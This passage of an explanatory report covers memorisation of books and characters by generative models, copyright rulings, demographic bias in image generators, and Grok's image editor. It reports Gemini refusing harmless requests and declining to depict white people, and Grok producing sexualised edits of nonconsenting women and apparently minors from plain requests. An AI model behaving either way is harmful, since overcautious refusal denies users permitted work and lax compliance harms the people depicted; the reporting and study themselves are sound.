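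On LAION-Face, raters' confidence that they were looking at a playground fell by 2.3 points on the seven-point scale, while the change on CC3M was not significant. This is probably because every picture in LAION-Face contains a face, and the faces in playgrounds mostly belong to children, so the filter removed most of the playground pictures too. More than half the pictures in CC3M contain no people, which probably left enough pictures of empty playgrounds for the model to learn from.

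Mothers did not become harder to generate, but they looked about 12 years older in pictures from the filtered CC3M model and 9 years older in those from the filtered LAION-Face model. On LAION-Face, the prompts "mother" and "woman" also produced paintings and other stylised pictures more often, instead of photographs. The team also noticed more mothers with head coverings but did not measure this.

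Some of the damage might have come from the many harmless pictures the filter discarded by mistake. To check, the team trained more models using detectors with fewer false positives. On LAION-Face, mothers no longer looked significantly older and women no longer looked more stylised. On CC3M, however, playgrounds became significantly rarer, which had not happened with the cruder filter.

With a larger dataset, the model would probably generate playgrounds again, since more pictures of them would remain after filtering. Creţu and colleagues do not expect a larger dataset to correct how the model depicts mothers. Whatever the dataset's size, a filter for children discards pictures of young mothers holding babies more often than pictures of older women alone. A filter for sexual content can similarly shift the balance of men and women in the data.

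## Books and film characters reproduced by text, image and video generators

A generator can copy a protected work by memorising a particular passage or picture and reproducing it almost exactly, or by learning what a character looks like and drawing that character in new scenes. Anyone can check a memorised passage word by word against the original. But a model may have learned Spider-Man from film stills, toy advertisements and photographs of people in Halloween costumes, so there is no single original to compare its drawings with. A developer who wants to remove memorised books must first find out which ones the model has memorised, while for characters the harder problem is deciding what counts as the character.

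### How much of a book a model has memorised

In lawsuits over language models, authors tend to describe the models as machines that store copies of their books. Developers reply that the weights hold only statistical correlations. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested both claims on 14 models and 200 books. The books came from Books3, a file-shared collection of nearly 200,000 titles that Meta and others used for training. The team drew half of the sample at random and chose the rest, which included bestsellers, some obscure titles and works by authors who were suing Meta.

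They divided each book into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, starting a new one every ten characters. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 of them. The model receives the first 50 tokens of a stretch, and the test is how likely it is to continue with exactly the next 50. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the single tokens:

$$p = \prod_{t=51}^{100} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

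These are the probabilities whose logarithms make up the training loss, apart from a small adjustment for how the program picks tokens. A very low loss on a passage therefore means a high chance of reproducing it.

The product shrinks quickly. If the tokens have a typical probability of 0.99, $p$ is about 0.6, so the model reproduces the passage in about six attempts out of ten. At 0.9 per token, $p$ is about 0.005, or one attempt in 200. Prose that a model has never seen contains many words it cannot predict, and a few of them bring the product close to zero. Calculating $p$ doesn't require generating any text, because running the model once over the passage gives a probability for every token.

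Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as memorised if $p$ was at least 0.1%, or one success in a thousand attempts, which corresponds to about 0.87 per token. To check whether this threshold was too lenient, they also tested Meta's Llama models on a novel they could not have memorised, because it was published in 2025, after their training data ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, no passage reached a probability of one in a quadrillion. They also tested Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained without whole copyrighted books, on a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It could reproduce only four short parts of the book, all famous quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible.

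### Which books, and why

Most of the models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights, had memorised effectively all of George Orwell's *1984* and 96% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. These figures measure coverage, the share of a book's text, counted in characters, that lies in at least one passage with a probability above the chosen threshold. The table gives coverage at three stricter thresholds. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in a suit against Meta.

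| Model | Book | $p$ at least 1% | $p$ at least 10% | $p$ at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter* | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

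An average over all of Books3 hides individual books that a model has memorised almost entirely. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised perhaps 0.6% of the passages in the collection, and a defendant could truthfully cite that figure even though the model contained nearly all of *1984*.

Repetition in the training data probably explains much of the difference between books. A bestseller appears on the web in reviews, fan pages and lists of quotations as well as in Books3. The clearest evidence is that the seven largest models, from four companies, had all memorised the same two passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain famous lines that Cooper and colleagues found copied widely online. But the team did not train models with more or fewer copies of a book, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference is due to repetition.

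Larger models generally memorised more, but size alone does not explain the results. Llama 3.1 70B covered 49% of *The Alchemist*, compared with 4% for DeepSeek's 67-billion-weight model and 6% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Newer Llama models memorised more than older ones of similar size. Cooper and colleagues attribute this to choices in training, such as whether the developer deletes duplicates from the data, but developers rarely publish enough detail to show which choice mattered.

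The results also depend on how much of the text the model receives. When Llama 3.1 70B was prompted with text from *Beloved*, coverage rose from 12.5% with 50 tokens to nearly 80% with 800. A short prompt can fail to reveal most of what a model has memorised, as with GPT-2 and the digits of pi.

Cooper and colleagues got Llama 3.1 70B to produce a nearly exact copy of *Harry Potter*, a 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Memorising a book in pieces does not guarantee that a model can write it out from start to finish like this. The researchers gave the model the opening characters "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search, which keeps several likely continuations in play and settles on the most probable one. A program fed the model's output back to it, 50 tokens at a time. The only other help was the next chapter heading, inserted whenever the model tried to end the text.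 The team presents this as an extreme case and thinks that few people would pirate a novel this way, because there are easier ways.

A developer who wants to make a model unlearn books must first find which ones it can reproduce. These experiments took 394 days of computing on a single graphics processor to test 0.1% of Books3. At that rate, testing the full collection on all 14 models would take roughly a thousand years of processor time, although a developer could start with the bestsellers.

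### Single pictures and characters

Image generators also memorise some of their training images, but the known cases are rare. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 images from each caption. Each image started from different random noise, so nearly identical results suggested that the model had memorised a picture. They confirmed 109 near-copies, about one for every 3,200 captions, and most of those pictures had appeared at least 100 times in the data. Removing duplicates before training is an obvious precaution against such copying.

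Removing duplicates from the training data helps much less with characters, because a thousand different pictures of Mario are not duplicates. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested five image generators and one video generator on 50 well-known characters. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, was used to check whether the character in each picture was recognisable, and it was right about 82% of the time. When the prompt was only the character's name, Playground v2.5, the model studied most closely, produced about 30 of the 50 characters.

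Prompts often produced a character without naming it. For example, "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. To test this systematically, He and colleagues had a language model write 100 descriptions of each of 50 characters, about 60 words long and without the name. For each character, they used the description that the image model's text encoder placed closest to the name, and these descriptions produced 24 of the 50 characters. Lists of keywords also worked, especially words that often occur beside the character's name in LAION's captions. Five such words did almost as well as the full description, and twenty did better.

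The captions also suggest why this happens. Mario is probably the model's default for "videogame, plumber", much as 10:10 is the default time for images of clocks. A user who wants an original character can therefore get a protected one without asking for it. That user might still be liable, He and colleagues warn.

They then tried to stop the model from producing these characters without changing its weights. Services such as OpenAI's DALL·E 3 rewrite a user's prompt before the image model receives it, replacing "Mario" with a more generic description. In a simulation of this step, the number of recognisable characters fell from 30 to 14. The rewritten prompts that still produced a recognisable character contained more of the keywords associated with it. Steering each image away from the phrase "copyrighted character" made no difference, presumably because the phrase describes a legal status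 rather than an appearance. Combining rewriting with steering away from the character's name and ten associated keywords reduced the number to about 4. The images matched the general request, such as a cartoon mouse, as well as before.

The combined method worked on all four open image models, which still generated between 2 and 5 characters. It was weaker on the video model, VideoFusion, where the count fell from 28 to 11. To use the method, the service must also identify the character to avoid. He et al. assumed that it could do so from the prompt, which is easy when the prompt names Mario but harder when it only describes a plumber. DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named Mario or Batman, but some descriptions still produced protected characters.

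Newer models still have this problem. In *Unconsciously Forget*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used FLUX to generate pictures from prompts about characters, films and celebrities, then asked two AI models, GPT-4o and LLaVA, whether the pictures contained copyrighted content or features of the subject. For the "dev" version of FLUX, GPT-4o flagged 79% of the anime pictures, 48% of the comic-book pictures and 43% of the film pictures. LLaVA flagged 87% of the comic-book pictures, so the exact rates are unreliable.

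### Sora 2 and Seedance 2.0

OpenAI released Sora 2, a video generator with its own social app, on 30 September 2025. Within days, users had filled the app with clips of SpongeBob, Pikachu and other characters. OpenAI had expected studios that objected to opt out. On 3 October its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised rights holders finer control, closer to an opt-in system. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the big studios, replied that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job, not the studios'.

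In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 of its characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The ability to draw Mickey Mouse had been a liability in October, but the license made it a feature OpenAI could sell. A developer that had erased the characters from the weights would have had to train the model on them again. The arrangement did not last, because OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora.

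ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, met the same objections when it launched Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. A clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt spread widely, and its maker said it took a two-line prompt. Disney and Paramount sent letters demanding that ByteDance stop using their characters. The company promised stronger safeguards. When it added the model to its editing app CapCut in March, it said the app would block real faces and unauthorised characters.

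### What each side argues

Rights holders argue that AI companies control what their models reproduce. In its suit against OpenAI, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, said that the weights stored song lyrics and that ChatGPT could return them almost word for word. BananaIP's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* reports that GEMA also stressed that OpenAI chose the training data, designed the training and configured how the system turns probabilities into text. The photo agency Getty Images made the broader claim against Stability AI that Stable Diffusion's weights were an infringing copy because making them had involved copying its pictures, even if the weights stored none of them. Disney and Universal, which sued the image service Midjourney in June 2025, say that the company could block their characters with the kind of controls it already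 uses against violence and nudity. Warner Bros. Discovery filed a similar suit that September.

Developers answer that a model learns from works without storing copies of them. OpenAI told the Munich court that its models reflect statistical patterns across the whole dataset, that users' prompts and random sampling determine the output, and that European law permits copying for text and data mining. After losing, it said the court had misunderstood the technology, because the models hold no copies that anyone could simply call up (Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit*, 2026). Stability AI argued that an infringing copy must contain the work, and that users were responsible for what they generated. Midjourney relies on fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, and points out that its terms forbid users to infringe copyright. Developers can also cite measurements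 showing that most models had memorised little of most books.

### Whether the weights contain a copy

Two European courts answered the question differently within a week. On 11 November 2025, the Regional Court of Munich ruled on GEMA's case, which concerned nine songs, including "Atemlos" and "Über den Wolken", and the models GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had trained on the lyrics. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, simple requests such as "What are the lyrics to" followed by a title produced large parts of the lyrics, which were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. The court held that memorised lyrics are a reproduction even if the weights express them only as probabilities, and that GEMA did not have to show where in the model they were.

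The court also held that the exception for text and data mining did not apply. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* explains that the judges read it as covering temporary analysis, not lasting copies inside a model. They held OpenAI, not its users, responsible for the outputs. OpenAI has appealed.

The same court went further on 31 July 2026 in GEMA's suit against Suno, an American company whose model generates songs. The case involved hits such as "Mambo No. 5" and "Daddy Cool". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail and still counts as a copy. They found infringement in the training, the weights, the offering of the model to the public and its outputs. The training had taken place in the United States, and the judges considered and rejected a fair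 use defence. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno must pay damages but has announced an appeal.

The High Court in London decided *Getty Images v Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. By then Getty had dropped its claim about training, because it had no evidence that any took place in Britain, and its claim about outputs, after Stability AI blocked the prompts in question. Its remaining argument was that distributing Stable Diffusion in Britain meant importing an "infringing copy".

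Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that an infringing copy can be an electronic file, but held that it must contain the work at some point, and that the weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features" learned in training (Wiggin, 2025). Getty did win a narrow trade mark claim, because early versions of Stable Diffusion had put Getty's watermarks on some pictures. JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when deployed in the UK* reports that the judge attributed the watermarks to memorisation and overfitting, meaning that the model fitted its training pictures too closely.

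The Freelance describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting the English one. Their conclusions do conflict, but the cases rested on different facts. As Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes, both parties in London had agreed that the weights stored no visual information from Getty's pictures, so the judge never had to weigh evidence like that of Carlini or Cooper and their colleagues. In Munich, the central dispute was whether the models had memorised the lyrics. A photographer who could extract a picture from an image model might fare better in England than Getty did.

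Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, calling the point "both novel and important" (CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*). The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*). The European Union's highest court may also have to consider what chatbots reproduce. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that one of the court's advisers has suggested Google could be liable for Gemini answers that infringe copyright.

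Most American rulings have been about training. Cooper and colleagues cite two decisions that training a language model can be fair use, within limits. They note that courts have so far not accepted that a model is a derivative work, meaning an adaptation of the books it was trained on. They think their *Harry Potter* result strengthens the argument that a model is a derivative work, for some models and some books. The result also weakens class actions, in which one suit covers all authors, because each author would need a separate test. Lemley, who led the legal analysis with Amy Cyphert, has represented AI companies in copyright cases.

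### What a duty to remove would require

Under the Munich court's reasoning, an output filter is not enough, because the copy in the weights is itself an infringement. The developer needs a licence, a model trained without the songs, or an edit that removes them from the model. It is less clear how thorough the edit must be. Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno* describes the test as whether a simple, open-ended prompt can retrieve the entire work. An edit that stops simple prompts from doing so might then be enough, even if a longer prompt could still retrieve the text. A stricter court could require proof that none of the work remains, and the jump from 12.5% to nearly 80% for *Beloved* shows how far apart those standards are.

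If the English ruling stands, this part of copyright law does not require a developer to change weights that contain no copy of a work. Blocking prompts can then settle a dispute over outputs, as it did with Getty. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* doubts that this was much of a victory. The experiments with unnamed characters support that doubt, because a user can describe the same picture in other words. A win for the studios against Midjourney could have a similar effect, because a service that controls its own model can comply by adding filters.

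Open-weight developers risk greater liability because, if the weights are a copy, every download may distribute it. Cooper and colleagues conservatively assume a million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B, each of which could count as an infringing distribution of *Harry Potter*. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per infringed work and lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies, which could include the model. The researchers see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, but they would not protect every open model, for example one whose developer had deliberately duplicated particular books.

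Removal works much better for a song lyric than for a character. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on Creative Commons pictures. The training data contained no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it included visitors' own photographs from places such as Disney World. When prompted for Mickey Mouse, the model still produced an image that a court might well find too similar to the character.

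To be sure of removing Spider-Man, a developer might have to discard comic books, spiders and the combination of red and blue. The model would then also lose parodies, which the law often permits, and other superheroes in similar colours. No unlearning method can distinguish a parody from an infringement, because the difference depends partly on what the user does with the picture. Bogen and colleagues add that even a successful removal may not rid the whole service of the character, because a filter that blocks pictures of Spider-Man has to recognise him, and its developers would probably have to train it on such pictures.

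## Biased portraits, and Google's attempt to correct them in Gemini

An output filter can recognise Spider-Man in a single picture, but bias shows only across many, so researchers measure it by generating a large number of pictures from the same prompt and counting. If a share $p$ of $n$ pictures shows women, the margin of error at 95% confidence is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For 100 pictures split evenly between women and men, that is about ten percentage points. *GLEaN* (2026) shows such tendencies without numbers by blending more than 1,000 pictures from one prompt, such as "a nurse", into a single face.

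### Counting the people in the pictures

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi et al., 2022) found that even ordinary prompts mentioning only a trait, an occupation or an object produced stereotypes. Explicitly requesting a counter-stereotype did not solve the problem. In 2023, Luccioni and colleagues examined images of 150 occupations generated by Stable Diffusion and other models, and found that most of the people shown were men and most were white.

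In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested whether later versions of Stable Diffusion had improved. They generated 100 pictures for each of 20 occupations with each of four versions, from prompts such as "a photo of a surgeon". A face-analysis program, which agreed with a human reviewer on 48 of 50 pictures, classified 76% of the people as men. Men's average share of the US workforce across the same 20 occupations is about 50%.

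| Version | Men in the pictures | Women missing compared with the workforce, all 20 occupations | Same, 10 mostly female occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77% | 27 points | 41 points |
| 2.1 | 77% | 28 points | 40 points |
| XL | 81% | 31 points | 46 points |
| 3 Medium | 70% | 20 points | 26 points |

Women make up 92% of American hair stylists but only 31% of those drawn by the XL version. The difference between XL and 3 Medium is statistically significant (χ² = 66.8, p < 0.001) but small, with a Cramér's V of 0.13 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association).

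*BiasIG* (2026) also tested the XL version, and found it and six other open models fairly balanced by sex but much less so by race. The two papers probably reached different results because they used different prompts and scores. Wording alone can change the result. *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026) reports that Midjourney drew a man in 82% of pictures when the prompt named an occupation and in 66% when it described the role instead.

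*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) reports an even stronger effect of wording. In January 2026, Balestri tested two commercial generators with four phrases that seem interchangeable, generating 400 pictures per phrase with each model.

| Prompt | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99% | 14% |
| "an individual" | 92% | 10% |
| "a person" | 64% | 1% |
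| "someone" | 28% | 1% |

Women made up 62% of the people in the two models' images combined, but neither model was that balanced on its own. About 96% of the people each model generated were white, and the program classified none of Gemini's 1,600 as Black.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) reports that, for prompts about individuals such as "a doctor", 79% of the people GPT-4o drew were men, down from 86% with DALL·E 3. The share of white people fell from 90% to 67%. OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times, and for 54% of the prompts GPT-4o drew the same gender every time. Neither OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 nor its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) gives any such measurement.

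There is less evidence on video. *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026) measured how strongly Sora's videos associated 17 occupations and 7 awards with particular races and genders, and found that the associations mirrored real-world demographics.

Showing groups in equal numbers would not remove every bias, since a model can also portray them differently when the prompt specifies who should appear. For *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (2026), Alvero, Dennison and colleagues generated 51,300 faces with 27 systems, including recent commercial ones. The prompts combined 14 racial, ethnic and national categories with two sexes and eight occupations, and never mentioned looks. Two programs trained on human ratings then scored the faces for attractiveness. For every system, both programs scored white faces higher on average than Black or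 Nigerian ones.

A bias towards white faces in the programs themselves could explain only part of the gap. The two programs' scores for white and Black faces differed by 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in photographs of real people, and by 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated pictures. The scores agree only moderately with human judgements, so the exact size of these differences means little. The pictures may still affect how people judge others. In an experiment with 570 people, those who had seen generated faces chosen for their attractiveness rated real job candidates as less hireable than other participants rated the same candidates.

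### Do models exaggerate their training data?

Gupta and Brown call a model's departure from workforce figures "amplification". Whether a model exaggerates its own training data is a separate question, and Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined it for Stable Diffusion 1.4. For each of 62 occupations they calculated

$$A = |G - 50| - |T - 50|$$

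where $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and $T$ the percentage in the training pictures. A positive $A$ means that the model's output is further from an even split than its data. They generated 500 pictures per occupation from each of four prompts, and compared them with training pictures whose captions named the occupation. The average $A$ was 12.6 points. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures, but only 10% of the generated ones.

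Seshadri and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the captions. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected: captions did so for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. The test prompts never mention it. An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 pictures of welders:

| Caption (invented figures) | Women | Men | Share of women |
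|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions gender ("female welder") | 240 | 160 | 60% |
| Does not ("welder") | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| All pictures | 300 | 700 | 30% |

A model that fitted this data perfectly would draw women for about 10% of prompts that just say "welder". It seems to exaggerate the gender imbalance by 20 points when compared with all 1,000 pictures, since $|10-50| - |30-50| = 20$, but it does not exaggerate it at all when compared with the 600 pictures whose captions resemble the prompt.

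The results on the real data were similar. Leaving out captions that mention gender reduced the average $A$ from 12.6 to 8.7 points, and also choosing the captions most similar to the prompts reduced it to 4.4. Using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced it to 0.7. The explanation convincingly accounts for most of the gap, but two of the four prompts still showed statistically significant amplification after both corrections. Stable Diffusion's text encoder may also add bias, but nobody outside OpenAI can check because the encoder's training data is secret.

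This doesn't help a user who types "engineer" and gets one woman in ten pictures, but it suggests a remedy. In the invented example, deleting the gender words from every caption would raise the default share of women from 10% to 30% without adding any training pictures. However, the model would no longer learn from those captions what "female welder" means.

### How a filter for sexual images removed women

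OpenAI found in 2022 that filtering training data can make a model more biased. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed sexual and violent pictures from the data for DALL·E 2. To test the filters, OpenAI trained one version of an earlier model, GLIDE, on the full data and another on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first version drew more men than women, and the second drew almost only men.

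OpenAI suspected two causes: the data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have been biased too. The filter made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. That difference seems too small to explain the result. If both words had been equally common before, women's share of the mentions would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%. Perhaps the filter removed a much larger share of some kinds of pictures than others, or caption words are a poor measure of what it removed.

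The company corrected the shift by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight. It trained a small classifier to estimate whether a picture $x$ came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and multiplied the picture's training loss by

$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

A picture with an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered set gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so it counts as much as four ordinary pictures. The extra weight on pictures that resemble the deleted ones makes up for the deletions. After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its output was much closer to the unfiltered model's, and the frequencies of the two words returned to within about 1% of their original values.

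The weights correct only the imbalance that the filter added, not the imbalance in the original data, from which the unfiltered model had already learned to draw mostly male CEOs. OpenAI later made the filters for DALL·E 3 less strict, which reduced the bias against generating women, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google tried to correct the default with the image generator it added to its Gemini chatbot at the beginning of February 2024, which was built on a model called Imagen 2. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explains that the company tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world, but he does not describe the tuning in detail. According to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures*, the chatbot rewrote users'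 prompts to add diversity, as ChatGPT had done with DALL·E 3.

If the invented welder model draws women 10% of the time, and the chatbot adds "female" to a share $q$ of the prompts, women will appear in $q + 0.1(1-q)$ of the pictures. To reach 50%, the chatbot must change about 44% of the prompts. The same rule makes no sense for German soldiers of the 1930s, because their actual appearance is documented.

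Users soon found such cases. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool’s controversial responses ‘completely unacceptable’* (2024) reports that Gemini drew women or people of colour when asked for Vikings, Nazis or the Pope, and sometimes declined to depict white people at all. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February. The next day, Raghavan said that the tuning had not allowed for prompts that "should clearly not show a range", and that the model had become so cautious that it refused harmless requests. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff that the responses were unacceptable and promised more testing and a better launch process.

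Semafor's reporter blamed the errors on the safeguards around the model rather than the model itself. If the prompt rewriting was the main cause, Imagen 2 may have been able to draw a historically accurate soldier but received the wrong instructions. Google could then fix the errors without retraining the model. Dave Willner, who had led trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but would take a lot of work.

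Google restored Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people later in 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, first for paying customers. Google's *New in Gemini* mentions technical improvements and better tests but does not explain what now determines who appears in the pictures. In Balestri's test in January 2026, a newer Google model drew a white woman most of the time. The test cannot show whether Google's corrections affected that result.

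The episode also affected American policy. In July 2025, President Trump signed an order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", that tells agencies to buy only neutral, nonpartisan models. The order (White House, 2025) cites a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It names no company, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links the example to Gemini and a similar Meta tool. The order says the model was "trained" to put diversity before accuracy, whereas the reports from 2024 attribute the changes mainly to the layer around the model.

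Developers can test for this kind of error. OpenAI's 2025 evaluation included prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which variety would be a mistake. GPT-4o drew the expected people 97% of the time, and DALL·E 3 92%.

### What removal could mean for a stereotype

A developer who erases nudity aims for a rate of zero. Pictures of engineers have to show somebody, so a developer who makes men rarer in them makes other people more common and has to choose the new shares. For hair stylists, the developer must decide whether 92% should be women, as in the American workforce, or half, and whether the share should change for a user in another country. These are value judgements, and OpenAI stated in 2025 that its measurements do not imply a single "correct" balance.

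Changing the weights still requires that choice. Researchers have rebalanced portraits with closed-form weight editing, which calculates new weights directly instead of through further training, but they must specify what should replace the old default. An edit also gives every user the same new default, while a program that rewrites prompts can take the user's country or the historical setting into account. OpenAI has said it would like defaults to depend more on where the user is.

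Resistance to retraining matters much less for an edit that corrects bias than for one that removes sexual images, because anyone who wants a male engineer can ask for one and the model should comply. It is harder to make the edit affect only prompts that leave open who should be shown. The edit should change the results for "a doctor" but not for "a doctor in 1850", and a developer needs to test both.

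Corrections for bias also need testing on negative subjects, such as prisoners. In the Sora study, instructions to avoid bias reduced the measured associations, but applying them blindly could shift harmful associations towards groups that were already marginalised. For example, a rule that makes pictures of judges more diverse may also make pictures of prisoners more diverse.

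## Grok's image editor: safeguards placed around the model

Gemini's historical portraits went wrong largely because the controls around the model changed pictures too readily, whereas the controls around Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, let too much through. xAI runs Grok on its own computers, and people reach it through a website, an app or the social network X, which has the same owner. The company could therefore check every request and picture, and adjust those checks without changing the model's weights.

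### How the edits spread

xAI had allowed explicit material for some time. In August 2025 it gave Grok's website a "spicy mode" that could produce nudity. In late December it added an image editor to X. Anyone could reply to a photograph there, tag Grok and ask for a change, and the edited picture appeared in public under the original post.

Gold reports in *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’* that, according to the detection company Copyleaks, the trend may have started with adult performers who asked Grok for sexualised pictures of themselves to use as advertising. Almost at once, users made similar requests about women who had apparently never consented. Many asked Grok to put a woman in a bikini.

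xAI's own rules prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children, but users needed no tricks to get round them. According to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), plain requests were enough. An unnamed source told Gold that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" in Grok. Three members of xAI's small safety team had announced their departure in the preceding weeks, without giving reasons.

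### Counting the pictures

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, collected 20,000 pictures that Grok posted on X between 25 December and 1 January, without selecting them by content. In 53% of them, people wore minimal clothing such as underwear or bikinis, and 81% of those people were women. (Gold gives the 53% as a share of the pictures of people, which would make the share of all pictures lower.) About 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger, though not necessarily in minimal clothing. AI Forensics (2026) used Google's Gemini model to estimate ages and cautioned against generalising beyond the sample.

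A second count came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It took a random sample of 20,000 pictures Grok posted from 29 December to 8 January and classed about 65% as sexualised, as reported in The New York Times' *Musk’s AI chatbot flooded X with millions of sexualised images in days*. The group classified the pictures with OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, and people checked every one that seemed to show a child (Red Hot Cyber). Scaled up to everything Grok posted, the sample gives about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children, according to Digital Watch's *Analysis reveals Grok generated 3 million sexualised images*. The figure for children must be based on only about 100 pictures in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,500 to 27,500.

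The researcher Genevieve Oh followed Grok's account for 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 "sexually suggestive or nudifying" pictures an hour, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026). That is around 60% of the hourly average implied by the three million figure. The two counts used different definitions and periods, so they don't necessarily conflict.

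None of these counts measured consent, so a performer's advertisement and an edit of a classmate's photograph made without consent each counted as one sexualised picture. But AI Forensics found that 95% of the messages to Grok were replies to other people's posts, which suggests that many users were editing somebody else's photograph.

The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, reports in *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) that its analysts found criminal images of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok. Users of a dark-web forum had boasted of making such images with it.

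### What xAI changed

At first, the companies put the responsibility on users. Musk wrote on 3 January that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, and X said it removed such content and suspended accounts. On 9 January X restricted image generation to paying subscribers. Verified users made 22% of the pictures before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability".

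On 15 January X announced that it had taken measures to stop Grok's account on the platform from creating intimate pictures of people. The share of pictures showing people in minimal clothing had already dropped from about half to below 10% on 13 and 14 January. AI Forensics took this as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards, and the Centre for Information Resilience's *Grok'd* (2026) concludes that even basic safeguards can reduce abuse. The paywall may also explain part of the drop, since people who paid may have asked for different things from those who did not.

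The new limits were also patchy. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the restrictions did not cover Grok's app or website. AI Forensics examined 2,000 conversations with Grok and found that the overwhelming majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported some of this content to French regulators because the people shown might be minors. As of 20 January, Grok could still produce sexualised pictures of individuals.

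The difference between X and the app suggests that xAI had tightened the controls on one product and left the model's ability in place. Editing the weights would have affected every product that used that model.

### The suits by Virginia and Oregon

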